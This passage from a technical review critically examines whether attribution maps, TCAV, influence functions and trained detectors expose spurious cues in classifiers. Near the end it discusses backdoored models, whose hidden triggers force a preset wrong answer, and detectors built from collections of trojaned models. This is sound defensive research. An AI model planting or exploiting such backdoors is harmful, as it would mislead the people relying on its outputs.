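All these methods mark words in the text that the model is classifying. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, also look at the training texts behind a prediction. Their method, training-feature attribution, works in three steps:

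1. It scores each training example by its influence on the prediction, using either an approximation of influence functions or the similarity between the two texts inside the model.
2. It finds the words responsible for that influence. One version takes the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} I(z_t, x_i, y_i)$, where $I$ is the influence of training text $x_i$, with label $y_i$, on the prediction for test text $z_t$.
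3. It shows the highlighted training texts to the investigator, or counts which words come up most often.

In their example, a classifier calls the harmless tweet "yo! that's sick" toxic. Training-feature attribution could retrieve the training tweet "shut up!" and highlight the exclamation mark. It can also reveal a pattern that the test input doesn't contain, as in a later experiment by Bacha and George that traced a misclassified sheep image to a red square in a training image.

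The researchers first tried the method on 100 IMDB test reviews that each contained a rating. When they replaced each rating with the opposite extreme, 38% of the predictions flipped, so the model did rely on the ratings. Integrated Gradients ranked a number among the top five tokens in 78% of the reviews. The best version of training-feature attribution did so in 99%, and the worst in only 48%.

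They also looked for artifacts that nobody had reported. In a dataset of tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither, they collected the top words for misclassified tweets and left out those in a hate-speech lexicon. Ordinary attribution produced the period, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". Training-feature attribution produced "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". They then masked these tokens one at a time. Masking "white" flipped 33.3% of predictions, "you" 13.6%, "@" 10.5% and "!" 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token.

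This is evidence that the classifier relies on the listed tokens, and the researchers had no particular token in mind when they began. But they knew earlier work had found racial bias in this kind of classifier, so they had reason to expect some fault. Not every token on the list is clearly spurious. "White trash" is an insult, so it can be a legitimate sign of toxicity.

Their other discovery concerns BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. For questions the model got wrong, the most influential training examples often had the same form as the question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" The researchers reworded these questions as "Is X and Y the same?" This should not have changed any answers, but 10% changed. When they used "Is X different from Y?", every answer should have flipped, but only 23% did. The model handles the wording badly, but the question form doesn't predict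 either answer, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't fully fit their definition of an artifact.

They say the method's biggest caveat is that it needs a "good" validation set. The investigator has to start with texts on which the cue causes trouble, and she may not have any such texts if she doesn't know the cue.

### A user study with nine participants

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether people could find a cue with these explanations. They planted three kinds of cue in IMDB reviews. They inserted six neutral adjectives into positive reviews, replaced the names in positive reviews with six common first names, and arranged for male pronouns to appear only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. The cues did not predict sentiment in the test reviews.

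The participants were nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. Each completed three tasks, with a different explanation method and kind of cue each time. In each task they saw ten misclassified reviews with explanations and could type in their own texts to see how the model responded. They then named the most likely cue and the label it went with.

| Explanation | Found the cue | Queries to the model | Minutes |
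|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw whole training examples mostly gave up early. With training-feature attribution, students found the cue almost half the time, but each method had only nine sessions. There was also no group without explanations, so some of the successes may have come from the queries. The researchers had told the students that the cues were specific words whose presence or absence went with the sentiment, a useful hint that an investigator looking for an unknown cue would not have.

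Bastings and colleagues give another reason for caution about the comparison. They cite a result from Pezeshkpour and colleagues in which ordinary attribution methods found single tokens planted in SST2 with only 12–13% accuracy. They explain that these baselines averaged the numbers in the gradient vector, which works poorly for BERT. In their own test on the same dataset, averaging gave a precision of 0.41 to 0.43, and the L2 norm gave 0.99. So averaging probably explains much of the failure, though not all of it. If the user study also used averaging, the participants with Integrated Gradients may have had worse maps than necessary.

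### Cues that are not particular words

Bastings and colleagues chose cues made of tokens partly because attribution maps assign scores to tokens. They doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights.

Word overlap is a spurious cue that is hard to recognize in an attribution map. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence implies another, and many models predict that it does too often when the two sentences share words. In the examples that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used to test this, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. A map that correctly marked all the shared words would highlight the entire second sentence, and the reader couldn't tell from it that the model was relying on the overlap rather than on the particular words.

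Training-feature attribution helps a little, because sentences in the training data overlap only partly. The top word in the influential training pairs appeared in both sentences in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the version, compared with 17% for a random choice. But the researchers counted shared words because they already knew about the overlap.

Style and length raise the same problem. If a classifier relies on formal language, the evidence is spread over the whole text, and each highlighted word looks ordinary.

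Combining many maps makes some word patterns easier to see. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) took 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative, kept the five highest-scoring tokens of each, and sorted the reviews into five clusters. The top terms of one cluster were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". In that cluster, 98% of the reviews contained a rating, though the cluster held only half of all the reviews with ratings. An investigator could find this list odd without already suspecting ratings. However, a list of top tokens doesn't show their order or how they relate to each other.

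Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, instead search for patterns directly by fitting a grammar to the dataset and looking for structures that predict the label. In a dataset of sentence pairs, they found that when one sentence replaced the other's subject with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman", the label was "contradiction" 91% of the time. The grammar describes the data, so someone still has to test whether a model relies on the pattern.

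*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) includes that test. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes possible cues as small programs that return true or false for any text. The procedure keeps the cues that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits texts to remove each cue while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction shifts. For natural language inference, this test confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on six. The procedure rediscovered several patterns, including word overlap and negation.

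*UNMASK* uses no attribution maps, and each of its cues has a definition that anyone can check. The investigator doesn't need a hypothesis because the language model proposes them, but the method misses any cue the model doesn't propose.

### Large language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full test by Bastings and colleagues on a current large language model. Researchers often evaluate newer methods by removing tokens instead. For instance, *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-based methods that beat established ones in 10 of 12 such comparisons across six language models. Removal tests can show that a method finds influential tokens, but not whether it would expose a spurious cue.

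Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*. They gave models a prompt with 10 to 100 examples of a task, only one of which determined the rule. If "aa" becomes "aaaa", the rule could be to add two letters or to double them, but if "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", it must be to add two. A good attribution method should therefore rank that example among the top two. The models were from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

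Hiding one example at a time generally worked best. Among the gradient-based methods, the plain gradient norm tended to do best, as it had on BERT, and Integrated Gradients did worst. But the gradient-based methods tended to get worse as the models got larger, and three of the six tasks were hard for every method. These tasks don't test spurious cues, because the decisive example is legitimate evidence. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a method that works on a small model will work on a large one.

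In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a spurious cue in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by putting one actor's name in positive movie reviews and another's in negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, inserting the name tied to the wrong class lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. At 1%, the model misclassified every review with the wrong name inserted.

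They then compared the attribution scores of a planted name with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME and a new method based on the model's attention heads separated the two better than Integrated Gradients did. But this comparison requires knowing which name is the cue. If a cue occurs in 0.3% of the training reviews, an investigator who reads ten of them at random has only about a 3% chance of seeing it. Even if she sees it, actors' names are common in movie reviews, so a highlight on one might not make her suspicious.

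## Comparing explanations of a model that uses the cue and one that does not

An attribution map can highlight a hospital tag or a planted name only if the input contains one. If an investigator has only inputs without the cue, the maps can reveal the model's reliance on it only if that reliance changes them in some other noticeable way. Adebayo and colleagues (ICLR 2022) looked for such a change by comparing maps from models that rely on a cue and models that do not, using the same images. They concluded that attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation are ineffective for detecting unknown cues, but their measurements of attribution maps support a narrower conclusion.

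### Three tasks, three cues and the spurious score

The experiments used three image tasks. In the first, models sorted hand X-rays into five age classes, from infancy to post-puberty, after training on 12,282 images. In the second, they graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, after training on 5,778 images. In the third, they told ten dog breeds apart. The researchers planted a cue in one class at a time: the hospital tag "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they stamped the tag on every image in the pre-puberty class. They trained five small convolutional networks and five ResNet-50s from different random seeds.

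For a cue $c$ with aligned class $j$, the spurious score can be written as

$$SC_{c,j}(f) = P\bigl(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr),$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $x + c$ is the image with the cue added. Suppose a model puts 160 of 200 untagged hand X-rays outside the pre-puberty class. If the tag moves 150 of them into it, the score is 150/160, or 0.94, and the model counts as reliant because it exceeds 0.85. If the tag moves only 8, the score is 0.05. That is below the limit of 0.1 for a clean model, but a clean model must stay below the limit for all 15 combinations of the five classes and three cues.

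Even then, the model may rely on other spurious cues. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the original data may contain some, and the score rules out only the three they tested.

### Measuring how alike two maps look

The researchers compared maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. For a small window $x$ in one map and the matching window $y$ in the other, it is

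$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for maps with no structure in common.

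Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. They justify this scale by noting that two images of random noise score below 0.00023 and natural images score below 0.005.

They then define a known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD), a cause-for-concern measure (CCM) and a false alarm measure (FAM), with a variant of FAM called FAM-GT. The "ideal map" in the table marks only the cue.

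| Measure | What it compares | Desirable score |
|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | The reliant model's map of a cue-bearing input with the ideal map | High |
| CCM | The reliant and clean models' maps of the same cue-free input | Low |
| FAM | The reliant and clean models' maps of the same cue-bearing input | Low |
| FAM-GT | The clean model's map of a cue-bearing input with the ideal map | Low |

The CCM is a proxy for the case where the investigator does not know about the cue. If a model that uses the cue produces maps of ordinary images that look just like those from a model that does not, the maps give the investigator no reason for concern.

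### The tag results

The researchers tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Method | Tag: K-SSD | Tag: CCM | Tag: FAM | Blur: K-SSD | Blur: CCM | Blur: FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
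| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

For the input gradient and the tag, the K-SSD of 0.65 means that the reliant model's map of a tagged X-ray is moderately similar to a map that marks only the tag. The CCM of 0.37 means that the two models' maps are only weakly similar for X-rays without the tag. The FAM of 0.51 means that their maps are moderately similar for X-rays with the tag, even though only one of the models uses it.

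Only one of the models uses the tag, so their maps should differ most when it is present. It is therefore odd that the FAM is higher than the CCM. A likely explanation is that the tag has sharp edges, which show up in both models' maps. Adebayo and colleagues infer from the higher FAM that the methods are more likely to raise false alarms than to expose a defective model on inputs without the cue. The comparison doesn't show this, because a high CCM also counts against a method.

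FAM-GT is better evidence of false alarms. For the input gradient on hand X-rays, FAM-GT is 0.56, so the clean model's map is nearly as close to the ideal map as the reliant model's, which scores 0.65. On dog breeds, the clean model's map is closer to the ideal than the reliant model's, at 0.76 versus 0.71. Guided Backpropagation has the highest K-SSD in all three tasks, but also the highest FAM-GT. An investigator who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have some reason to test it, but little basis for concluding that the model relied on it.

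However, a map can score high against the ideal map without marking the tag. Most of an ideal map for a small tag is black, and wherever both maps are black the formula gives $c_1c_2/(c_1c_2) = 1$. If the tag covers 2% of the image, a completely black map would score well above 0.9. Real maps aren't completely black, but their scores depend on both how well they mark the tag and how dark they are elsewhere. So neither 0.65 nor 0.56 measures how clearly a reader would see the tag.

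### The blur results and a conflict in the appendix

The K-SSD for the blurred background is 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods work poorly for this less visible cue even when the investigator knows about it.

Some of this gap may come from the size of the cue. If the background fills 60% of an image, the ideal map is bright over that whole area, and a blank map would score only about 0.4. A map that marks a few scattered parts of the background would also score badly, though it might lead a reader to look there. K-SSD scores for a small tag and a whole background are therefore hard to compare.

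The appendix raises a more basic problem. It has another set of results for the hand X-rays, with a row labeled "SISM-GT" that the paper never defines. The label probably means a spurious image and a spurious model compared with the ground truth, which would make it the same quantity as the K-SSD. For the tag, the two sets of numbers are reasonably close. For the blur they are not:

| Method | Tag: K-SSD | Tag: "SISM-GT" | Blur: K-SSD | Blur: "SISM-GT" |
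|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.92 |

If both rows measure the same thing, at least one set of blur scores is wrong. If the higher scores are correct, Guided Backpropagation marks the blur as well as it marks the tag, and these results would no longer support the claim that attribution fails on blur. The researchers may instead have used a different ideal map or processed the maps differently. The paper doesn't give enough detail to settle this.

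Other evidence supports the general claim about less visible cues. Zhou and colleagues found that no method reliably detected the less visible alterations in their bird photographs. But the figures of 0.13 to 0.35 are weak evidence by themselves.

### The maps do differ on cue-free inputs

The paper's conclusion about unknown cues depends mostly on the CCM. A high CCM means, by definition, that a method is unlikely to alert an investigator to such a cue. Adebayo and colleagues find that the methods have a high CCM for the tag and the stripes.

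The scores for the tag don't fit that reading very well. For the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the CCM is between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, apart from two scores just above 0.4. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, produces maps that look much alike. So for three of the four methods, reliant and clean models have visibly different maps even when the tag is absent.

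The blur is even more puzzling because its CCM, at 0.22 to 0.38, is lower than the tag's for those three methods in every task. This should make the blur easier to detect on cue-free inputs. The paper notes that the finding about the CCM "reverses" for the blur, but still concludes that all the methods struggle to reveal it.

Researchers choose the SSIM score at which two maps count as similar. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) requires a score of at least 0.99, a threshold it takes from research on how people perceive image quality. By that standard, even Guided Backpropagation's maps differ between the models.

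### Different random seeds could explain the difference

Weak similarity between the two models' maps would be evidence that attribution can reveal the cue, if the cue caused the difference. But two networks end up with different parameters even when they learn the same task from the same data, and their maps may differ for that reason alone.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which Adebayo also co-wrote, compared the maps from two copies of the same network trained on chest X-rays from different starting points. The average SSIM between the two copies' maps for SmoothGrad was 0.176 on a task about collapsed lungs and 0.270 on one about pneumonia. For the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, it was below 0.5 on both tasks. The researchers had not planted a cue for one copy to use and the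 other to ignore.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, got a similar result with photographs. They trained two ResNet-50s on separate sets of 500,000 images from ImageNet. The average SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.163 for the input gradient, 0.227 for SmoothGrad and 0.270 for Integrated Gradients.

The five exact scores are all lower than the CCM of about 0.37, so ordinary differences in training can make maps at least as different as those of the reliant and clean models. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different images and networks, and Arun and colleagues kept the sign of the attribution scores while the input gradient in the ICLR paper ignores it. But they still show that a CCM of 0.37 could be unrelated to the tag.

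Adebayo and colleagues had five clean and five reliant models, so they could have compared 10 pairs of clean models as well as 25 mixed pairs. If the clean pairs scored about 0.38, a CCM of 0.37 for the mixed pairs would show no effect of the tag. If the clean pairs scored 0.80, the tag would be the most likely reason for the mixed pairs' lower score. The paper reports standard errors for the CCM but no comparison of this kind. A small standard error only shows that the average is precise.

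SSIM may also pick up the wrong kind of difference. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows mathematically that uncorrelated noise makes the SSIM between two maps very low, so a method can get a "good" CCM just by producing noisy maps. Consistent with this, Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharp outlines, has the highest CCM. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that the CCM barely separates an ideal heatmap (0.991) from pure noise (0.996).

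A high SSIM can also be misleading, because two maps with a high SSIM can still differ in the pixels a person would probably look at first. In Ye and Farnia's experiment, the two networks' Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM of 0.872, but their 500 most important pixels hardly overlapped, with an average overlap score of 0.110 out of 1.

The paper sets its similarity scale using unrelated images, which are a poor guide to attribution maps. Arun and colleagues also paired maps of different X-rays at random, using a single trained network. Similarity still averaged 0.20 to 0.24 for the input gradient and about 0.31 for SmoothGrad. Maps from one method share a texture regardless of what they explain, so the "weak similarity" band may contain maps with almost nothing meaningful in common.

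### What an investigator could do with the difference

Even if the missing comparison showed that the tag changes the maps of untagged X-rays, that might not help the engineer with the knee X-rays. The CCM compares a reliant model with a clean one, and she has only the model the hospital gave her. She would need to know what a clean model's map should look like to see anything wrong.

It is also unclear what the investigator should expect to see. A model that relies on a tag for pre-puberty still has to tell the other four age classes apart, and it presumably uses the bones to do so. On an untagged hand, a faithful map might therefore mark the same bones as a clean model's map, and the similarity would be correct. Alternatively, the model may treat the missing tag as evidence against pre-puberty, in which case a faithful map should highlight the empty corner where the tag would be. That highlight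 would be a useful clue, but SSIM reduces the comparison to one number, which doesn't show whether the maps differ by a highlighted corner or by scattered noise.

At most, CCM measures whether the explanations of the two models differ. A low CCM therefore doesn't show that a person could find the cue, and a high one doesn't show that the method is unfaithful. The paper's user study examines whether people do find a difference.

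### Most samples may contain the cue

The CCM also assumes that the investigator sees only cue-free inputs, which is unlikely when the cue is common. If pre-puberty X-rays make up a fifth of the data and all of them have the tag, a random sample of ten has about an 89% chance of including a tagged one.

For a common cue, the K-SSD is a better guide than the CCM to whether attribution methods reveal cues the investigator doesn't know about, even though the K stands for "known". The attribution map of a tagged X-ray is the same whether or not the person looking at it has heard of the tag. But the K-SSD doesn't measure whether someone with no suspicion would notice the tag and decide that it doesn't belong.

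The CCM applies if the engineer has no training data and tests the model on X-rays from a hospital that uses no tags. Those X-rays have no tag for an attribution map to mark, and the paper gives no good evidence that anything else in the map would reveal that the model relies on tags.

### TCAV needs someone to propose the concept

The paper also tests two kinds of explanation that don't assign scores to pixels. One is TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the investigator chooses. It works in three steps:

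1. The investigator collects images that show the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and other images for comparison.
2. She trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their representations in one layer $l$ of the network. The classifier's weights $\theta_C^l$ give the direction in that layer that corresponds to concept $C$.
3. For images of class $k$, she computes $\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot \theta_C^l$, where $f_l(x)$ is the image's representation in the layer and $h_{l,k}$ turns that representation into the score for the class. A positive value means that a small step toward the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it is positive.

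For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used six clinical concepts, the finger joints and bones that a radiologist inspects to judge age. They used 325 images for each concept and trained the linear classifier 100 times so that a concept wouldn't seem important by chance. They then applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of scores could come from the same distribution.

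When the cue was among the concepts, the TCAV test detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When the cue was left out, the clinical concepts showed no significant difference between reliant and clean models. TCAV also seemed less prone to false alarms than the attribution methods.

The result without the cue is plausible, but a nonsignificant test is weak evidence that two models are the same, especially with so few concepts. The more important limitation is that TCAV gives no score for a concept that nobody proposes. An investigator who never thinks to test hospital tags will get no score for them, even if she sees a tag in every X-ray.

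A variant called ACE is meant to remove this limitation by cutting images into segments and using groups of similar segments as concepts. The researchers checked whether its segmentation step isolated their cues. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Influence functions need a revealing example

The other kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a particular prediction. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image $x_t$, which measures the model's error, would change if training gave slightly more weight to the training image $x_i$:

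$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\,g_t^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

Here $g_t$ and $g_i$ are the gradients of the two images' losses with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Roughly, a training image has a large influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that substantially changes the loss on the test image.

This calculation can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues applied it to linear models they had trained to imitate the networks. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs, so the rankings describe the networks only approximately.

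When a test image contained the cue, the most influential training images for a model that used the cue more often contained it too. This was true of all three cues, including the blur. An investigator looking at a tagged X-ray could in principle notice that the top training images are also tagged and become suspicious.

The same result can look reassuring to someone who checks only the labels. A common test of such rankings is the identical class metric, the share of top training images that belong to the test image's class. This metric rose for the models that relied on the cue. If the top ten training images for a tagged pre-puberty X-ray are all tagged pre-puberty X-rays, the metric is 100%, although the model may have matched them by the tag rather than the bones.

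When the test images lacked the cue, the metric didn't differ significantly between models that relied on the cue and clean models. The researchers conclude that it is critical to use a test image with the tag, which requires the investigator to know about the tag in advance.

That is probably too strict. As with attribution maps, a random test image may happen to have the tag. And because every pre-puberty image in the contaminated training set has the tag, even an untagged pre-puberty X-ray should bring up tagged images, as long as the ranking favors its own class. The investigator would then have several tagged images in front of her, though she would still have to notice the tag and test whether the model uses it. The identical class metric can't measure this because it uses only the labels of the retrieved images.

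## Automatic detection of hidden reliance from explanations

An attribution map could contain evidence of a spurious cue that no reader would notice. The comparisons of reliant and clean models did not rule this out, because they reduced each pair of maps to a single similarity score. Two studies from 2022 searched for such evidence automatically. One trained a classifier on explanations from many reliant and clean models, and the other measured how far a model's explanations were from those of a dozen normal models.

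### A classifier in place of the investigator

Cardozo and colleagues train a classifier to decide, from a single explanation, whether the model being explained relies on a cue. Their Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) is the classifier's accuracy on models not used in its training. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The idea comes from information theory. Let $X_1$ be the distribution of explanations from reliant models and $X_0$ the distribution from clean ones. If both groups are equally common, the classifier's expected loss in bits is

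$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(X_0, X_1) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{KL}(Y|x \,\|\, f_\theta(x))\bigr].$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The last term is the extra loss from the classifier's errors in estimating the probability that explanation $x$ came from a reliant model. If that term were close to zero, the loss would measure how much an explanation reveals about reliance, in the same unit for heatmaps and all other explanations. The classifiers' probability estimates usually weren't good enough for that, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

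For each cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean networks to recognize shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks in each group, and they tested it on the other 30, using new images. The first dataset, dSprites, contains simple flat shapes such as hearts and ovals. The cues were a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. These are the scores for heatmaps from Integrated Gradients:

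| Cue | All images | Aligned class, no cue | Other classes, no cue | Aligned class, with cue | Other classes, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The 0.84 for the square is the most interesting result for unknown cues. The images belong to the aligned class but have no square, yet the classifier can identify a reliant model from a single heatmap 84% of the time. One possible reason is that the reliant models' outputs depend on the corner even when it is empty, so their heatmaps highlight it. A person might notice that too, so this score alone doesn't show that people can't see the evidence.

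The scores for cue-free images of other classes are harder to explain. On 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered 3D objects, they were between 0.98 and 1.00 for all three cues. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person, and they conclude that explanations often contain evidence people cannot perceive, though they didn't test this with participants.

Lists of influential training images were more informative than heatmaps on dSprites, with scores of 0.80 to 0.89, but they scored only 0.68 to 0.87 on 3dshapes.

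The researchers also tried the score on artificial heatmaps. Their ideal heatmaps mark the shape for the clean model and, for the reliant model, the stripe or the place where it is missing from an image of the aligned class. The EDS clearly separated ideal heatmaps (0.82) from pure noise (0.51), while the cause-for-concern measure (CCM) barely did (0.991 and 0.996). The high CCM for noise may depend on how the researchers scaled the maps, since Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between two images of random noise.

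### The detector has seen the cue before

The classifier is trained on models with the same planted cue as the models it later classifies. Its user may not know about the cue, but whoever built the classifier had to choose it. To build one for the knee X-rays, the engineer would have to train dozens of networks on images with the hospital tag. If she had already thought of the tag, she could test for it directly.

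The near-perfect scores on 3dshapes could also have little to do with reliance. With ideal heatmaps, the classifier would score about 0.5 on cue-free images of other classes, because both networks should be using the shape. But the reliant and clean networks were trained on different data, which may have changed their heatmaps in other ways that the classifier could learn to recognize. Testing on unseen networks rules out memorization of individual networks, but the classifier could still have learned some other difference between the two groups.

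The published scores all come from testing the classifier on the same cue it was trained on. A useful check would be to train it on networks that rely on the square and test it on networks that rely on the stripe. If it still worked, explanations would contain a general sign of reliance that might also appear with unknown cues.

Even for a familiar cue, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.84 would produce many false alarms if few models relied on the cue. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models rely on it, and the classifier misclassifies 16% of each group. It would flag 42 reliant models and 152 clean ones, so only 22% of its alarms would be correct. The investigator could combine several maps from each model, but that helps less if the classifier makes the same mistake on all of them.

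### Twelve normal models and no example of the cue

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, removed the need for examples of the cue. Their detector only has a set of normal models, and it checks whether a new model's explanations are unusual by comparison. For an image $x$, let $z$ be the new model's explanation and $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ the explanations from the $n$ normal models. The anomaly score is

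$$A(x) = \frac{\bar d_{\text{new}}}{\bar d_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad \bar d_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i), \qquad \bar d_{\text{normal}} = \binom{n}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j),$$

where $d$ is a distance that tracks how different two pictures look to people. The top is the new model's average distance from the normal ones, and the bottom is their average distance from each other. If normal maps differ by 0.20 on average and the new model's map differs from them by 0.26, the score is 1.3.

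The denominator measures how much maps vary between normal models, a comparison the CCM lacks. For the normal models, the researchers trained 12 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different random seeds. They averaged the anomaly score over 50 ordinary ImageNet images and flagged a model if its average was higher than that of every normal model.

They tried this on 24 anomalous ResNet-50s. Ten had been trained in ways that changed them broadly, for example on very noisy images. The methods flagged nearly all of these ten, but most also had visibly lower accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have caught those.

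The other 14 models are a better test. Four were trained on data in which 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the images had the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner. Six had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer chosen in advance. One was trained on photographs with blurred faces, and three were trained without images of one class. The table shows how many each method flagged.

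| Method | Printed class number (4) | Backdoor (6) | Blurred faces (1) | Missing class (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Caricatures are synthetic images, not attribution maps, and show what a layer of the network responds to.

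Integrated Gradients flagged all four models with the spurious cue, even though none of the 50 images contained the printed number. This is fairly good evidence that reliance on a cue can change the maps of cue-free images by more than a new random seed does. The result held when the researchers computed the distance with two other networks. But four models with one kind of cue are a small sample, and the same method flagged only one of the six backdoored models.

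Some of the other results depended on the choice of distance. Guided Backpropagation flagged four backdoored models in the main analysis, but five with one alternative distance and one with the other. Both alternatives also led it to flag one of the three models with a missing class.

Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, since their normal models differed only in the random seed, so they take a failure as strong evidence that a method isn't sensitive enough. That conclusion seems too harsh when the anomaly is a missing class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 50 random images have only about a 5% chance of including one from the missing class. The model may process all the other images normally, in which case a faithful map should look normal too. The same applies to a backdoor when none of the images has the trigger.

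The rule could also flag normal models. Even with a fair comparison, a thirteenth normal model would have about a 1 in 13 chance of getting the highest score. The study tested no additional normal models, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

### Finding the images that reveal the problem

A high anomaly score doesn't reveal what is wrong with a model, so Denain and Steinhardt separately tested whether the scores for single images could identify the inputs on which the model behaves abnormally. They mixed 40 normal images with 40 affected ones, such as those with the printed number or the backdoor trigger. They then calculated how often a random affected image had a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, which would be 50% by chance.

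For backdoors, the four attribution methods scored between 94% and 100%. Integrated Gradients had flagged only one backdoored model when given ordinary images, but it scored at least 94% on every backdoored model once half of the images contained the trigger. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from the choice of images.

The results for the printed number were weaker. Integrated Gradients scored 82%, 77% and 85% for the models trained with the number on 10%, 30% and 50% of their images, but only 42% for the model trained with it on every image. That model was much less accurate on ordinary images, so its maps of unmarked images may have been just as abnormal as its maps of marked ones. Grad-CAM scored between 53% and 55% for all four models, which is close to guessing.

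The image scores are probably more useful to an auditor than the overall flag. Without any hypothesis about the cue, she could sort a large collection of images by anomaly score and look for something the top images have in common. The collection would have to include images with the cue, and she would have to recognize it. The affected images would also usually make up much less than half of an actual collection.

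### Detectors trained on collections of trojaned models

The most extensive tests with labeled reference models come from security research. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US government program on trojans, also called backdoors. Research teams received models labeled as clean or trojaned, built detectors, and submitted the detectors for testing on models the teams had not seen.

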